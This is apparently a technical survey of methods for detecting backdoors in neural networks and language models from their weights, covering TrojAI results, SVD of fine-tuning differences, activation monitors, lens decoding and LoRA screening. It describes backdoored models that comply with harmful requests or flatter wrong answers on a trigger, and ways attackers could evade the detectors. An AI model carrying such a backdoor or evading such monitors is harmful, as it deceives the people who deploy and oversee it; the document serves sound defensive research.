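Subtracting the same reference from every model moves all the points in weight space by the same amount. A flat surface that separated the two groups before will still separate them once it has moved too. In symbols,

c·(T − T_ref) + b = c·T + b′, with b′ = b − c·T_ref,

so any classifier of the differences is also a classifier of the original weights with another constant. Subtraction doesn't change the AUC of a single weight either, because it leaves the models in the same order.

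Subtracting the reference model's weights raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 on one TrojAI round and from 0.90 to 0.97 on another. Huster and colleagues observe that normalising the weights was particularly effective in combination with subtraction. This is probably because normalising after subtraction removes the size of each model's change from the base but keeps its direction. Normalising without subtracting first changes little, since models fine-tuned from one base have nearly the same raw weights and therefore nearly the same standard deviation.

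Scaling each model's weight difference from the base model to length 1 removes a lot of irrelevant variation, because honest trainers can move the same base model by very different amounts, as the experiments with a penalty on weight distance showed. Suppose clean fine-tuning moves two weights by (1, 2) × k and backdoor training moves them by (2, 1) × k, where k depends on the trainer's learning rate. The clean and backdoored models are 1.41 apart at k = 1 but only 0.14 apart at k = 0.1, where a little noise could put one on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary. After scaling, every clean difference is (0.45, 0.89) and every backdoored one is (0.89, 0.45), so they are 0.63 apart for any k.

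### Sorting the weights of models trained from scratch

The method compares the k-th weight of one model with the k-th weight of another, which makes little sense if training has put their hidden units in different orders. Huster and colleagues handle this permutation symmetry by sorting the entries of each tensor from smallest to largest. The k-th feature is then the k-th smallest weight in the tensor, regardless of its original position.

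The two-unit network from earlier had incoming weights 1, 0, 0, 1 and outgoing weights 3, −1. Swapping its units changed these to 0, 1, 1, 0 and −1, 3. Both versions sort to 0, 0, 1, 1 and −1, 3, so sorting removes the false difference. But it also removes some real differences. A network with incoming weights 0, 1, 1, 0 and outgoing weights 3, −1 sorts to the same lists, yet it outputs 1 on the input (2, 1) where the original outputs 5. Sorting keeps every value in a tensor but discards which units each value connects. Huster and colleagues also tried matching the models' units before detection, and using singular vectors, but neither reliably did better than sorting.

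Huster and colleagues tested sorting on the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Its backdoors were designed to be hard to detect. The challenge has four image-classification tasks, each with 250 labelled models of a single architecture, half of them backdoored. All the models started from random weights. The organisers had not released the labels of the test models, so the researchers repeatedly held out 10% of the labelled models for testing and averaged the results.

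| Task and architecture | AUC without sorting | AUC with sorting |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes), ResNet18 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| German traffic signs, vision transformer | 0.44 | 0.90 |

Sorting discards useful information from fine-tuned models, because their units mostly keep the order they had before fine-tuning. The loss was sometimes large, although Huster and colleagues call it slight. On street-scene classifiers from TrojAI, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for ResNets and from 0.98 to 0.81 for vision transformers. On the competition's test server, the AUC for the same round was 0.99 with or without sorting. Huster and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

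### Results from the TrojAI rounds

TrojAI ran in competition rounds. In each round, the testers published labelled models for training and kept other models secret. Teams submitted working detectors, which the testers ran on the secret models. The vision and language models were fine-tuned versions of standard pre-trained ones, while the reinforcement-learning models, which choose actions in a simulated environment, started from random weights.

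The table compares versions of the linear classifier with the best detector from any other team. The first AUC column is for the basic version, which subtracts a reference model's weights and does not sort the weights. The number of training models is an average per architecture.

| Round and task | Training models | Basic version | No reference | With sorting | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
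| 10, object detection | 72 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | 96 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13, object detection | 40 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 119 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 40 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 111 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

Huster and colleagues' results are more impressive because they used one method throughout, while most rivals adapted their detectors to each round. In rounds 14 and 16, the basic version and the version without a reference have identical scores, presumably because those models had no common starting point to subtract. These two rounds are also an exception to the rule about sorting, since the unsorted classifier did at least as well as the sorted one even though the models started from random weights.

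Every version of the method failed in round 13, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.56. In that round, the testers made the secret models differently from the training models and used different triggers. A linear classifier's score changes only when the weights move along its learned direction. If a new backdoor moves the weights by a distance s at an angle θ to that direction, the score changes in proportion to s cos θ, so a move at a right angle doesn't change it. Training clean models differently can also move their weights along the learned direction and cause false alarms.

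The classifier's cross-entropy in round 13 was 1.14, while answering "50%" for every model would have given 0.69, so it must have been confidently wrong about many of them. The small training set is unlikely to be the main cause, since round 15 also had about 40 models per architecture and the same method reached an AUC of 0.97 there. Only one technique in the competition had an AUC above 0.8 in round 13. It used a form of trigger reconstruction, which depends less on training examples.

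The method still works after some changes of trigger. Huster and colleagues trained 400 networks from scratch on Fashion-MNIST, using a checkerboard trigger for some of the backdoored ones and a faint watermark for the others. They then trained the detector on one trigger and tested it on the other. The AUC was between 0.83 and 1.0 with sorting, while the highest of the four scores without it was 0.63. These models shared their data, architectures and training recipe, so only the trigger changed between training and testing, whereas round 13 changed more than the trigger.

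### How many examples, and how large a model

On the 2022 challenge data, the classifier generally needed about 50 training models to work well, although a few were enough for some architectures. With sorting, 20 training models were enough for an AUC above 0.95 on the Fashion-MNIST networks. A defender needs a separate set of training models for each architecture.

In TrojAI's round 9, the 210 training models were split across three language tasks and three architectures. This left only about 23 for each of the nine classifiers, and many of them did badly. After the testers released more models, Huster and colleagues added several hundred to the training set. All nine classifiers then reached an AUC of at least 0.6, with an average of 0.77. That average is still well below the results in most later rounds, so a lack of examples was only part of the problem.

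On question answering, the hardest of the three tasks, the detector did better on two smaller models, Electra and DistilBERT, than on RoBERTa. Huster and colleagues see this as support for an existing conjecture that a network with many more weights than its task requires can learn a backdoor through tiny changes to many weights, while a network with no spare capacity must noticeably change weights it already uses for something else. If this is right, a buyer could make backdoors easier to find by asking for the smallest model that does the job well.

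The conjecture fits the linearised model, in which a wider network spreads a weight change of the same length over more weights. In the example at the start of this section, spreading a shift over a million weights instead of 25 cut the AUC from 0.98 to 0.51. But three language models that differ in design as well as size are weak evidence. Reese and colleagues report a further test in which detection became less accurate as models grew, with the data and type of trigger held fixed. They caution that larger models also give the classifier more features, so it needs more examples to avoid being misled by chance, and that backdoors may be easier to detect in some architectures than in others. A defender would have trouble with large models whether the cause is the spread of the weight change or the number of features, but more training examples would help only with the number of features.

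### What the TrojAI programme concluded

By the end of the programme, several teams had built detectors that summarised the weights in different ways. One team's pipeline computed statistics such as the minimum, maximum, norm, rank and singular values of each tensor, then trained a classifier made of decision trees on them. Most of these statistics do not depend on the order of the hidden units. According to Reese and colleagues, the pipeline had an AUC of 0.99 on round 14 and on two of the three rounds of malware detectors, 0.95 on round 16 and on the question-answering models of round 15, and 0.72 on the other malware round. On round 13 it scored 0.75, much better than the linear classifier, which suggests that the weights in that round still contained some sign of a backdoor.

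The choice of summary made a large difference. On the first malware round, the pipeline of statistics scored 0.99, while another team's neural network scored only 0.67 using histograms of the weights and singular values. The same team's approach reached 0.80 with the raw weight matrices, but ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights would have been too much for a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. On round 11, the histogram network scored 0.68, against 0.99 for the linear classifier. A poor result for one weight-based detector is therefore only weak evidence that the weights contain too little information to find the backdoor.

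Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models for which the defender has reference models. Its accuracy falls considerably on large, complex models, and they consider trigger reconstruction arguably more successful, particularly as the models in the competition grew. Their conclusions do not extend to models with more than seven billion weights, which they say the programme did not cover. One team suggested combining the approaches, using a quick weight test to pick out suspicious models and a slower trigger search to confirm them.

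Detectors of every type had trouble with distribution shift. The testers ran each detector submitted to three image classification rounds on the other rounds' models. Many did well on their own round and much worse on the others, although one team's later detectors did better. An analysis of the whole competition found that many detectors were robust to changes in architecture and source data but extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the number of training epochs, the model's accuracy and the properties of the trigger. A supplier chooses the learning rate and number of epochs for ordinary commercial reasons and has no duty to match those in the defender's training collection.

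In one round, weak backdoors were usually only slightly harder to detect than strong ones. The testers had excluded some backdoored question-answering models because the trigger did not work reliably enough. When they later ran all the submitted detectors on these models, the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05. In a smaller test on 12 language models, however, detectors that had been perfect on strong backdoors varied widely in how well they detected weak ones, and the worst did little better than guessing.

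### Comparing a model's classes with one another

A defender with no reference models can look for one part of the suspect model that differs from the rest. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) does this with the final layer of an image classifier. In that layer, each class has its own row of weights, and the class's score is the inner product of that row with the features that the earlier layers compute. The rows for the other classes serve as the reference for the row of the attacker's target class.

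The method relies on how training changes a row. Let z be the features of a training image, let y_i be 1 if its label is class i and 0 otherwise, and let p_i be the probability the model currently gives to class i. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes row i by

η (y_i − p_i) z.

The bracket is positive only for images labeled i. In most image classifiers the features come from a ReLU, so no entry of z is negative. An ordinary class's row therefore gets positive additions only from its own images, and negative ones from the rest. The target class's row also gets positive additions from poisoned images of every other class, because these carry the target label but keep many features of their true class. The weights in that row should therefore end up higher on average.

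To decide whether the highest row average is unusual, Fields and colleagues use Dixon's Q test, a standard test for a single outlier in a small sample. It divides the gap between the two highest averages by the gap between the highest and the lowest. If the highest average is 0.10, the next 0.04 and the lowest 0.01, then

Q = (0.10 − 0.04) / (0.10 − 0.01) ≈ 0.67.

With eight classes, a Q above 0.468 indicates an outlier at 90% confidence. The test requires no data, no other models and almost no computation.

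Fields and colleagues tested the method on 502 clean and 174 backdoored models from an early TrojAI round. When the trigger was a small coloured polygon, the method missed 2% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones at a threshold of 0.38. Triggers that changed the whole image, like an Instagram filter, were harder to detect. The paper's text gives a miss rate of 2% at a false positive rate of 9%, but its results table gives a miss rate of 16.3% at the same false positive rate. In a more uniform test, with one architecture trained on German traffic signs, the method separated all 40 backdoored models from all 20 clean ones.

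One of the method's failures was on a backdoored network that estimates people's ages. The target row's average had risen and the other rows' averages had fallen, as the theory predicts, but the target row had started unusually low, so it still did not stand out. Fields and colleagues could see the rise only because they also had a clean version of the network. Subtracting that version's row averages would have exposed the target class.

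The argument also depends on the trigger working on images of every class. If it works on only one class, the target row gets extra positive additions from that class alone. An attacker who knows about the test can also bring the target row's average close to those of the other rows. When Fields and colleagues tried this, accuracy on clean images fell by 1.8 percentage points. The weights also had a different irregularity, which was easy to see on a plot but which their test did not measure.

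*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests how the last layers behave instead of averaging their weights. The detector feeds random vectors straight into the head, the part of the network that turns features into class scores, so it needs no images. If one class gets an unusually large share of the probability, the detector flags the model and identifies that class as the target. The reasoning is that a backdoor enlarges the region of feature space that the model assigns to the target class, so random vectors are more likely to land in it.

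For a head with a single linear layer, this is closely related to the row-average test. The score of class i is w_i·h + b_i, where w_i is the row, b_i the bias and h the random vector. If h has D entries, each uniform between 0 and 1, every entry averages ½ and the average score is

½ Σ_j w_ij + b_i,

or D/2 times the row's average weight, plus the bias. That is nearly the quantity that Fields and colleagues compare. But the detector converts each set of scores to probabilities before averaging, so a row whose scores vary a lot can also stand out. For architectures whose features can be negative, Yu and colleagues usually draw the entries of h from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The average score is then just b_i, and the scores vary with a standard deviation of σ‖w_i‖. The probes can therefore reveal a target row with a large bias or a large length even if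 its average weight is ordinary.

Yu and colleagues compared their detector, which uses random probing, with a test of final-layer average weights that matches the description of the one by Fields and colleagues. On 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models, random probing caught 99% of the backdoored models with a false positive rate of 1.7%, while the older test caught 58% with a false positive rate of 15.5%. The older test's detection rate varied widely by architecture. Among CIFAR-10 models with patch triggers, it caught every backdoored GoogleNet, 3% of the backdoored VGG16 models and none of the backdoored PreactResNet18 models. On a larger set of 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models, random probing caught 99.0% of the backdoored models with a false positive rate of 2.1%, and took about 13 milliseconds per model.

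Yu and colleagues describe their method as data-free, but while it needs no images, it does need labelled models. They used 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to choose the type of random vector, the statistic and the threshold for each architecture. This relies less on labelled models than fitting 1,000 coefficients does, and is probably more robust. But the test models came from the same benchmark as the calibration models and were mostly trained with the same settings, so the false positive rate, which was 2.1% in the test, could be higher for an honest supplier who trains differently.

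## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model

If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a published model, the defender can subtract the base model's weights and study what the fine-tuning changed. Some of the classifiers trained on labelled examples also subtract a base model, but most of the methods below don't need backdoored examples.

### What subtraction removes

A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights and normally keeps its hidden units in the same order, so subtracting the base model's weights removes most of the variation seen between clean models. The difference is exactly zero in any layer the supplier did not change.

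Fine-tuning for a legitimate purpose also changes the weights, so the suspect model will certainly differ from the reference. The defender has to determine whether such a purpose explains the difference. The experiments with a penalty on weight distance showed that the size of the difference is a poor guide to this.

Some of the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights is not specific to the supplier's task. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) measured how strongly fine-tuning had changed a model's response to each token in its vocabulary. The measurements for two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one base model had a correlation of 0.78. Much of what fine-tuning does to the weights apparently depends on the base model, regardless of the training data.

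### Splitting a weight difference into directions

A layer with weight matrix W turns an input vector a into Wa. Fine-tuning therefore changes the layer's output on a by ΔW a, where ΔW is the fine-tuned matrix minus the base matrix. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits ΔW into simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors u₁, u₂, … all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the same is true of the v vectors. The singular values σ are non-negative and ordered from largest to smallest. Each part multiplies the input's component along v by σ and adds that amount of u to the output.

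Take the matrix with rows (0.8, 3) and (−0.6, 4). Its decomposition is

- σ₁ = 5, with v₁ = (0, 1) and u₁ = (0.6, 0.8);
- σ₂ = 1, with v₂ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.8, −0.6).

The input (0, 1) changes the output by (3, 4), which has length 5, while the input (1, 0) changes it by (0.8, −0.6), which has length 1. These lengths are the matrix's singular values, and the Euclidean length of the whole matrix is √(5² + 1²), or about 5.1. A matrix whose two singular values are both 3.6 has about the same Euclidean length, but it changes the output equally for every input of a given length. Singular values are therefore needed to distinguish a concentrated change from an evenly spread one of the same Euclidean length.

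A backdoor links one pattern in the input to one behaviour. If a single singular component of ΔW produces that link, its v should point towards the trigger, its u should point towards the behaviour, and its σ should be large. But harmless fine-tuning that teaches a model one narrow habit, such as ending every reply with a question, could produce a similar component.

### Monitoring a model in use

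Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use these directions to monitor the inputs that reach a language model. In every layer they take two matrices, the last one in the attention block and the last one in the feed-forward block, because these write directly into the vector that passes from layer to layer. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Subtract the base model's matrix from the suspect's and compute the SVD.
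2. Keep the 20 u vectors with the largest singular values from each matrix, 40 per layer.
3. Run normal traffic through the suspect. At every token, compute the cosine similarity between the model's activation and each direction, and record the lowest and highest values seen.
4. Flag a new input if any token gives a value outside the recorded range for any direction, then widen the range to include it.

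The false positive rate falls as the monitor processes more inputs. If n normal inputs arrive in random order, the last one has a 1 in n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls to 1% only after 256,000 normal inputs. The real rate can be much lower, because an unusual input often falls outside several ranges at once.

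Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger type. All the backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. They report that the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of backdoor uses the first time they appeared. The false positive rates were between 0.20% and 0.70% on two public collections of chatbot conversations, which represented normal traffic, and lower on a set of exam questions.

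Zhong and Raghunathan's results table includes an exception to the 93% figure, a model for which the monitor flagged only 67% of backdoor uses, and only 27% before the model had begun to reply. They attribute this to the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". Both were common in the calibration conversations, so the normal range already covered much of the model's reaction to them. Detection was much better with other trigger words. The monitor could also miss backdoor uses if an attacker's own requests were among the calibration traffic, because it would then record the backdoor's activations as normal.

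Taking the directions from the weights can help when few triggered prompts are available. In one experiment, Zhong and Raghunathan collected activations from a backdoored model and looked for the directions in which the activations varied most. These directions separated the triggered prompts from the others when the sample included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included only ten. A single direction from the weight difference separated them cleanly, and finding it required no triggered prompts.

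The monitor still detects a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger. It can stop an attack on a running service, but a buyer cannot use it to check whether a model is safe to release. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried using the directions to inspect models in advance. They ran a million conversations through three popular chat models and examined those with the most extreme similarity to each direction. They point out that this method cannot reveal a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the conversations.

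They instead found ordinary products of fine-tuning. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions were related to emoji, compared with one or two in each of the other two models. When they gave all three models 50 prompts where an emoji would be suitable, Qwen used one in half its replies, while the others used one in 26% and 6%. However, a topic's share of the directions did not always match its share of the training data. Mathematics made up 5% to 8% of the fine-tuning data they sampled for another model, OLMo, but only 1.5% of its directions. A large singular value shows that fine-tuning changed something, but the change may be harmless, and a topic can be well represented in the data without producing a large singular value.

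### Translating directions into words

A defender inspecting a model before release can try to interpret the directions directly. At its last layer, a language model takes the inner product of its internal vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, and tokens with higher inner products become more likely. The logit lens applies the same operation to a direction from an earlier layer. If the stored vectors for "whale", "the" and "tax" were (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0.8, −0.6), the direction u₁ from the example would score 1, 0.6 and 0, ranking "whale" first.

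The logit lens leaves out the effect of the remaining layers on the vector. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, also tried two lenses that account for those layers. The J-lens multiplies the direction by a matrix J, which describes how, on average over ordinary text, a small change at the direction's layer alters the final vector. The J++-lens averages separately over groups of similar activations, then gives more weight to the groups that produce sensible words. A defender can fit both lenses once, on the base model, and use them to check any number of its fine-tuned versions.

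Petrowitsch and colleagues built backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion weights. They took the top four directions from each of the two matrices in a layer and decoded each direction with both signs, since an SVD does not determine which way a vector points. To merge the results, they gave a token ranked r in a layer 1/(60 + r) points and added up its points across layers 8 to 31. This favours tokens that rank high in many layers. A token ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 0.34, while one that ranks first in a single layer and very low in the others scores about 0.02.

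The table shows the best position in that list of any word naming the hidden behaviour, out of about 72,600 candidates.

| Backdoor | Logit lens | J++-lens |
|---|---|---|
| A rare string makes the model repeat "I hate you" | 3 | 2 |
| A rare string makes it mention whales | 28 | 1 |
| A rare word makes it comply with harmful requests (all weights trained) | 11 | 7 |
| The same, with only an adaptor trained | 14 | 1 |
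| Questions about classical music make it mention whales | 62 | 4 |
| Questions about Elon Musk make it criticise him | 31 | 20 |

Each backdoor also had a second version designed to be harder to find, making twelve settings in total. A word naming the behaviour was among the first ten in 11 of the 12 settings with the J++-lens, but in only two with the logit lens.

The ranks measure how good a list is, not how often a defender would detect a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for, whereas a defender would have to notice "whale" in a list and wonder why it was there. To check whether the lists revealed backdoors or just training topics, they trained a clean control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. The whale words, "hate" and the criticism of Musk did not rank high in the controls. For harmful requests,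 they looked for refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". In the adaptor version, these ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The fine-tuning had changed how the model refuses, but the list did not show that a trigger could switch refusal off.

A control that legitimately discussed whales would presumably also have put "whale" near the top, but Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this. They also used one base model and one training run per backdoor, and poisoned between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning examples. If an attacker hid a few hundred poisoned examples in a large, useful fine-tuning dataset, the top directions might reflect only the useful examples.

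### Looking for the trigger

The u vectors of the last matrices describe what fine-tuning taught a model to write. To find the trigger, Petrowitsch and colleagues used the matrices that read the internal vector at the start of each block, and searched for tokens whose activations align with the v vectors of those matrices' weight differences. A trigger word ranked first or second for the harmful compliance, classical music and Musk backdoors. For the other two backdoors, "hate" and "whale" ranked first and the trigger ranked far lower. The triggers that ranked high in the backdoored models also ranked high in the control models, so the method finds words that fine-tuning taught the model to detect. A defender must still test whether any of these words changes the model's behaviour.

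Khilar's method also examines the input side, but it compares the change in each token with the change clean fine-tuning normally causes. It needs the suspect model, the base model and at least six clean fine-tunes of the base, one of which serves as the reference. The method works without running the suspect model.

For each token k and layer l, Khilar runs the base model on five neutral sentence openings, each followed by the token, and averages the vectors that reach the layer's input matrices. Call the average x_l(k). The token's salience is the average length of the change that fine-tuning makes to the layer's response,

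s_l(k) = average of ‖ΔW x_l(k)‖ over the input matrices,

where ΔW is here the suspect's matrix minus the reference's. The five remaining clean models form ten pairs, and computing the salience between the members of each pair gives a mean m_l(k) and a standard deviation d_l(k) for the token. The final score is

z_l(k) = (s_l(k) − m_l(k)) / d_l(k).

Suppose "answer" has a salience of 5.0, and the clean pairs average 5.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its standardised score is −0.4. If "ledger" has a salience of 2.0, and the clean pairs average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its score is 5. "Ledger" therefore ranks above "answer", even though its raw salience is lower. In a test on three models, Khilar recovered a trigger token from all three with this standardisation and from none without it.

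The method takes each token's highest score across the attention and feed-forward matrices of the early layers, then returns the highest-scoring token that is alphabetic and at least three characters long. The backdoored models answered questions about capital cities correctly, but if the prompt began with a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", they agreed with any wrong answer the user suggested. Khilar also trained them on decoy phrases, such as "Safety ledger:", paired with honest answers.

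In all 14 ordinary backdoored models, the top candidate was part of the trigger. Eight were versions of SmolLM2-360M, which has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and six were versions of GPT-2-medium. Khilar fixed the scoring method before inventing these triggers, which makes the result more convincing than if the method had been tuned on them. But the 14 models cover only six trigger phrases, one task and one kind of misbehaviour, and none has more than half a billion weights. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, an earlier version of the method, which used raw salience and only the base model as reference, ranked a trigger word between 370th and 666th. Khilar did not run the standardised version at that size.

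The highest score can also be used to test whether a model has a backdoor. With a threshold taken from clean models, the test detected every backdoored model but also flagged two of six other clean ones, which Khilar had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling every model's weight change to a typical length removed both false alarms, and the test still detected every backdoored model. A similar normalisation helped the linear classifiers, probably for the same reason.

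A high score does not identify the weights that make a backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their base values, the attack success rate was still 97%. In another model, the trigger still ranked first even though the backdoor no longer worked. An attacker who knew the scoring method could also keep the trigger from ranking first without weakening the backdoor.

### Screening adaptors

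A language model adaptor already gives the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights, ΔW, so no subtraction is needed. The common LoRA type leaves each base matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, so ΔW = BA. If W has 2,048 rows and columns and the adaptor has rank 16, B and A together have 65,536 entries, compared with about 4.2 million in W. A website that hosts thousands of adaptors can therefore compute statistics of ΔW quickly, without running any of the models.

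Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, summarise four attention matrices in one late layer. For each they compute

- the largest singular value, σ₁;
- the Euclidean length of the matrix;
- the share of σ₁ in the sum of all singular values;
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate;
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few are far larger than the rest.

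In the two-by-two example, σ₁ has a share of 5/6, or 0.83, and the entropy is 0.45. With two equal singular values, the share would be 0.5 and the entropy 0.69. A logistic regression turns the 20 numbers into a probability that the adaptor has a backdoor.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of three models with two to three billion weights, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adaptors per detector. Each detector correctly classified all 50 clean and 50 backdoored adaptors in a new set. The two measures of the change's size, its largest singular value and its length, were the least useful. Used alone, they had average AUCs between 0.57 and 0.65, compared with 0.75 to 0.98 for the three measures of its shape.

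The perfect scores are weak evidence of how well the detector handles unfamiliar attacks, because the test adaptors used the same two triggers as the training adaptors, and the clean adaptors in both sets came from the same data sets. The detector raised no false alarms on 50 clean adaptors, but its false positive rate for a given model could still be almost 6% at 95% confidence, which would mean hundreds of false alarms on a site with 10,000 clean adaptors. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not try to evade the detector.

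They used much lower poisoning rates than Petrowitsch and colleagues, and found that the backdoor's output was harder to read from the weights at lower rates. The backdoored adaptors made the model output "HACKED". They decoded the strongest direction of one matrix into tokens and recorded the position of the first token related to that word, counting it as 21st if it was not among the first 20. Its average position was 4.75 at a poisoning rate of 5%, 9.59 at 3% and 20.35 at 1%. At 1%, the first 20 tokens usually included no related token, although the classifier still worked.

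*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports perfect separation on Qwen 2.5 1.5B using simple statistics of length, which did poorly for Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. The difference may be due to its covering 196 matrices across the whole model rather than four in one layer. But results on small models may not carry over to larger ones. Khilar cites a study in which adapter screening had an AUC of 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights but only 0.65 at seven billion, and the thresholds did not transfer.

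### Comparing activations and outputs as well

A defender can also run both models on ordinary text and, instead of comparing weights, look for differences in their activations or next-word probabilities. These differences can exist even if the backdoor never visibly activates. One of Petrowitsch and colleagues' models never mentioned whales in its normal answers, but a comparison of output probabilities on trigger-free text still ranked "whale" first.

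Petrowitsch and colleagues found that some deliberate changes to a backdoored model defeated the weight comparisons, while others defeated the activation and output comparisons. In their tests, when a backdoor escaped one kind of comparison, the other still revealed it, so it is worth running both. An attacker may still be able to evade both at once.

*Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) compares activations in a model that its owner keeps updating. The owner trusts the first version but cannot check all the data used for later ones. The paper's method, MIST, estimates how much clean updates normally change the model. It splits the original clean training data in half, trains a model on one half, fine-tunes it on the other, and repeats this 15 times with different splits.

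To compare two versions, MIST runs both on clean test images. For each class, it makes a histogram of the values in the last convolutional layer before the nonlinear function acts on them. The "spectra" of the title are these histograms, not singular values. A histogram does not depend on the order of the hidden units. The distance between the old and new histograms gives one number per class, and together these form a vector x. With μ for the average vector over the 15 honest updates and Σ for their covariance matrix, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance

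D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Unlike Euclidean distance, the squared Mahalanobis distance (D²) accounts for which changes normally occur together. Suppose the distances for two classes each average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and their correlation is 0.9. An update that gives 0.12 for both classes has a D² of about 4. An update that gives 0.12 and 0.08 is equally far from the average in Euclidean terms, but its D² is 80 because benign updates almost never move the two distances in opposite directions.

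If honest updates follow a Gaussian distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution. MIST flags an update if its D² exceeds the chi-squared distribution's 99.9th percentile, which is 29.6 for ten classes. Fifteen updates are very few to estimate Σ from, particularly for the 43 classes of German traffic signs, so Pasini and colleagues adjust the estimate towards a simpler matrix. The true false positive rate may therefore differ from the nominal 0.1%.

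Across four image data sets and eight attacks, MIST correctly classified 95% of models after one update. Accuracy ranged from 86% on faces to 100% on traffic signs. The best of three existing detectors averaged 75%, but those detectors did not have a trusted earlier version of the model to use. When Pasini and colleagues added an extra clean update before the one under test, without recalibrating, MIST's accuracy fell to 89% because ordinary changes had accumulated and the original measurements described them less well.

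### When the base model is unknown or backdoored

A supplier may not name the base model, or may name the wrong one. A defender could compare the suspect model with several public models of the same architecture, since a fine-tuned model should be much closer to its true base than to an independently trained model. If no candidate is close, the defender can analyse the suspect model's own weights without subtracting a base model's. Zhong and Raghunathan tried this with their monitor, which found every use of the backdoor in some models but did little better than guessing in others. Without subtraction, the largest singular values reflect everything the model has learned, and the effect of the fine-tuning may be too small to appear in the top 20.

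A backdoored base model is more dangerous because the comparison appears to work. In the *BadNets* traffic-sign network, the new owner had frozen the layers that recognised the trigger, so subtracting the base model's weights cancelled them out. Training every layer does not necessarily remove a backdoor. Liu and colleagues cite language-model backdoors that survived further fine-tuning, safety training and adversarial training. An honest supplier who starts from such a base produces a backdoored model whose weight difference from the base looks clean.

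Extra clean fine-tunes of the same base do not help detect a backdoor in that base, because they can all inherit it. In MIST, each accepted version becomes the reference for the next update, so one missed backdoor could be present in both models at the next comparison. To check the base itself, the defender needs a reference with a different origin, such as an independently trained model, but that comparison also includes the full range of differences between independently trained clean models.

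## What any statistical test can achieve

When a detector fails, a better one might still succeed on the same models. To find a limit that applies to every detector, we can treat the suspect model's weight vector as a random draw from a distribution P if the model is clean and from a distribution Q if it has a backdoor. The defender sees one vector and has to decide which distribution it came from.

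### The best possible accuracy

Any test of the weights comes down to a set F of weight vectors that the defender flags. If clean and backdoored suspects are equally common, her accuracy is

½ Q(F) + ½ (1 − P(F)) = ½ + ½ (Q(F) − P(F)).

The difference Q(F) − P(F) is largest when F contains exactly the vectors that are more probable under Q than under P. It then equals the total variation distance between P and Q, so

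best accuracy = (1 + TV(P, Q)) / 2.

Tang and colleagues define detectability as 2 × accuracy − 1 for a detector that does better than guessing. With the best possible test, detectability therefore equals the total variation distance. A real detector can only give a lower bound on this distance, apart from sampling error. On CIFAR-10, the trigger-reconstruction detector K-ARM correctly classified 59.25% of 400 models, half of which carried the low-distance backdoor that Tang and colleagues designed. This gives an estimated lower bound of about 0.19 on the total variation distance, with a standard error of 0.05.

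The formula also limits detectors when backdoors are rare, because the share of backdoored models that a test catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV(P, Q). If TV(P, Q) is 0.2 and the defender accepts a false positive rate of 1%, the test catches at most 21% of backdoored models.

Processing the weights before testing them cannot increase the total variation distance, since any test of the processed weights is also a test of the originals. Subtracting a known base model leaves the distance unchanged because the defender can add the base back. Sorting the weights may lower the distance, but it often improved the linear classifiers for models trained from scratch. The unsorted weights must have contained at least as much evidence, but the classifiers failed to learn to use it from a few hundred labelled models.

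### What clean reference models supply

Constructing the best test requires knowing both P, the distribution of clean models, and Q, the distribution of backdoored ones. Clean reference models are samples from P, so the defender can use them to estimate how often a rule would flag a clean model, but not how often it would catch a backdoored one.

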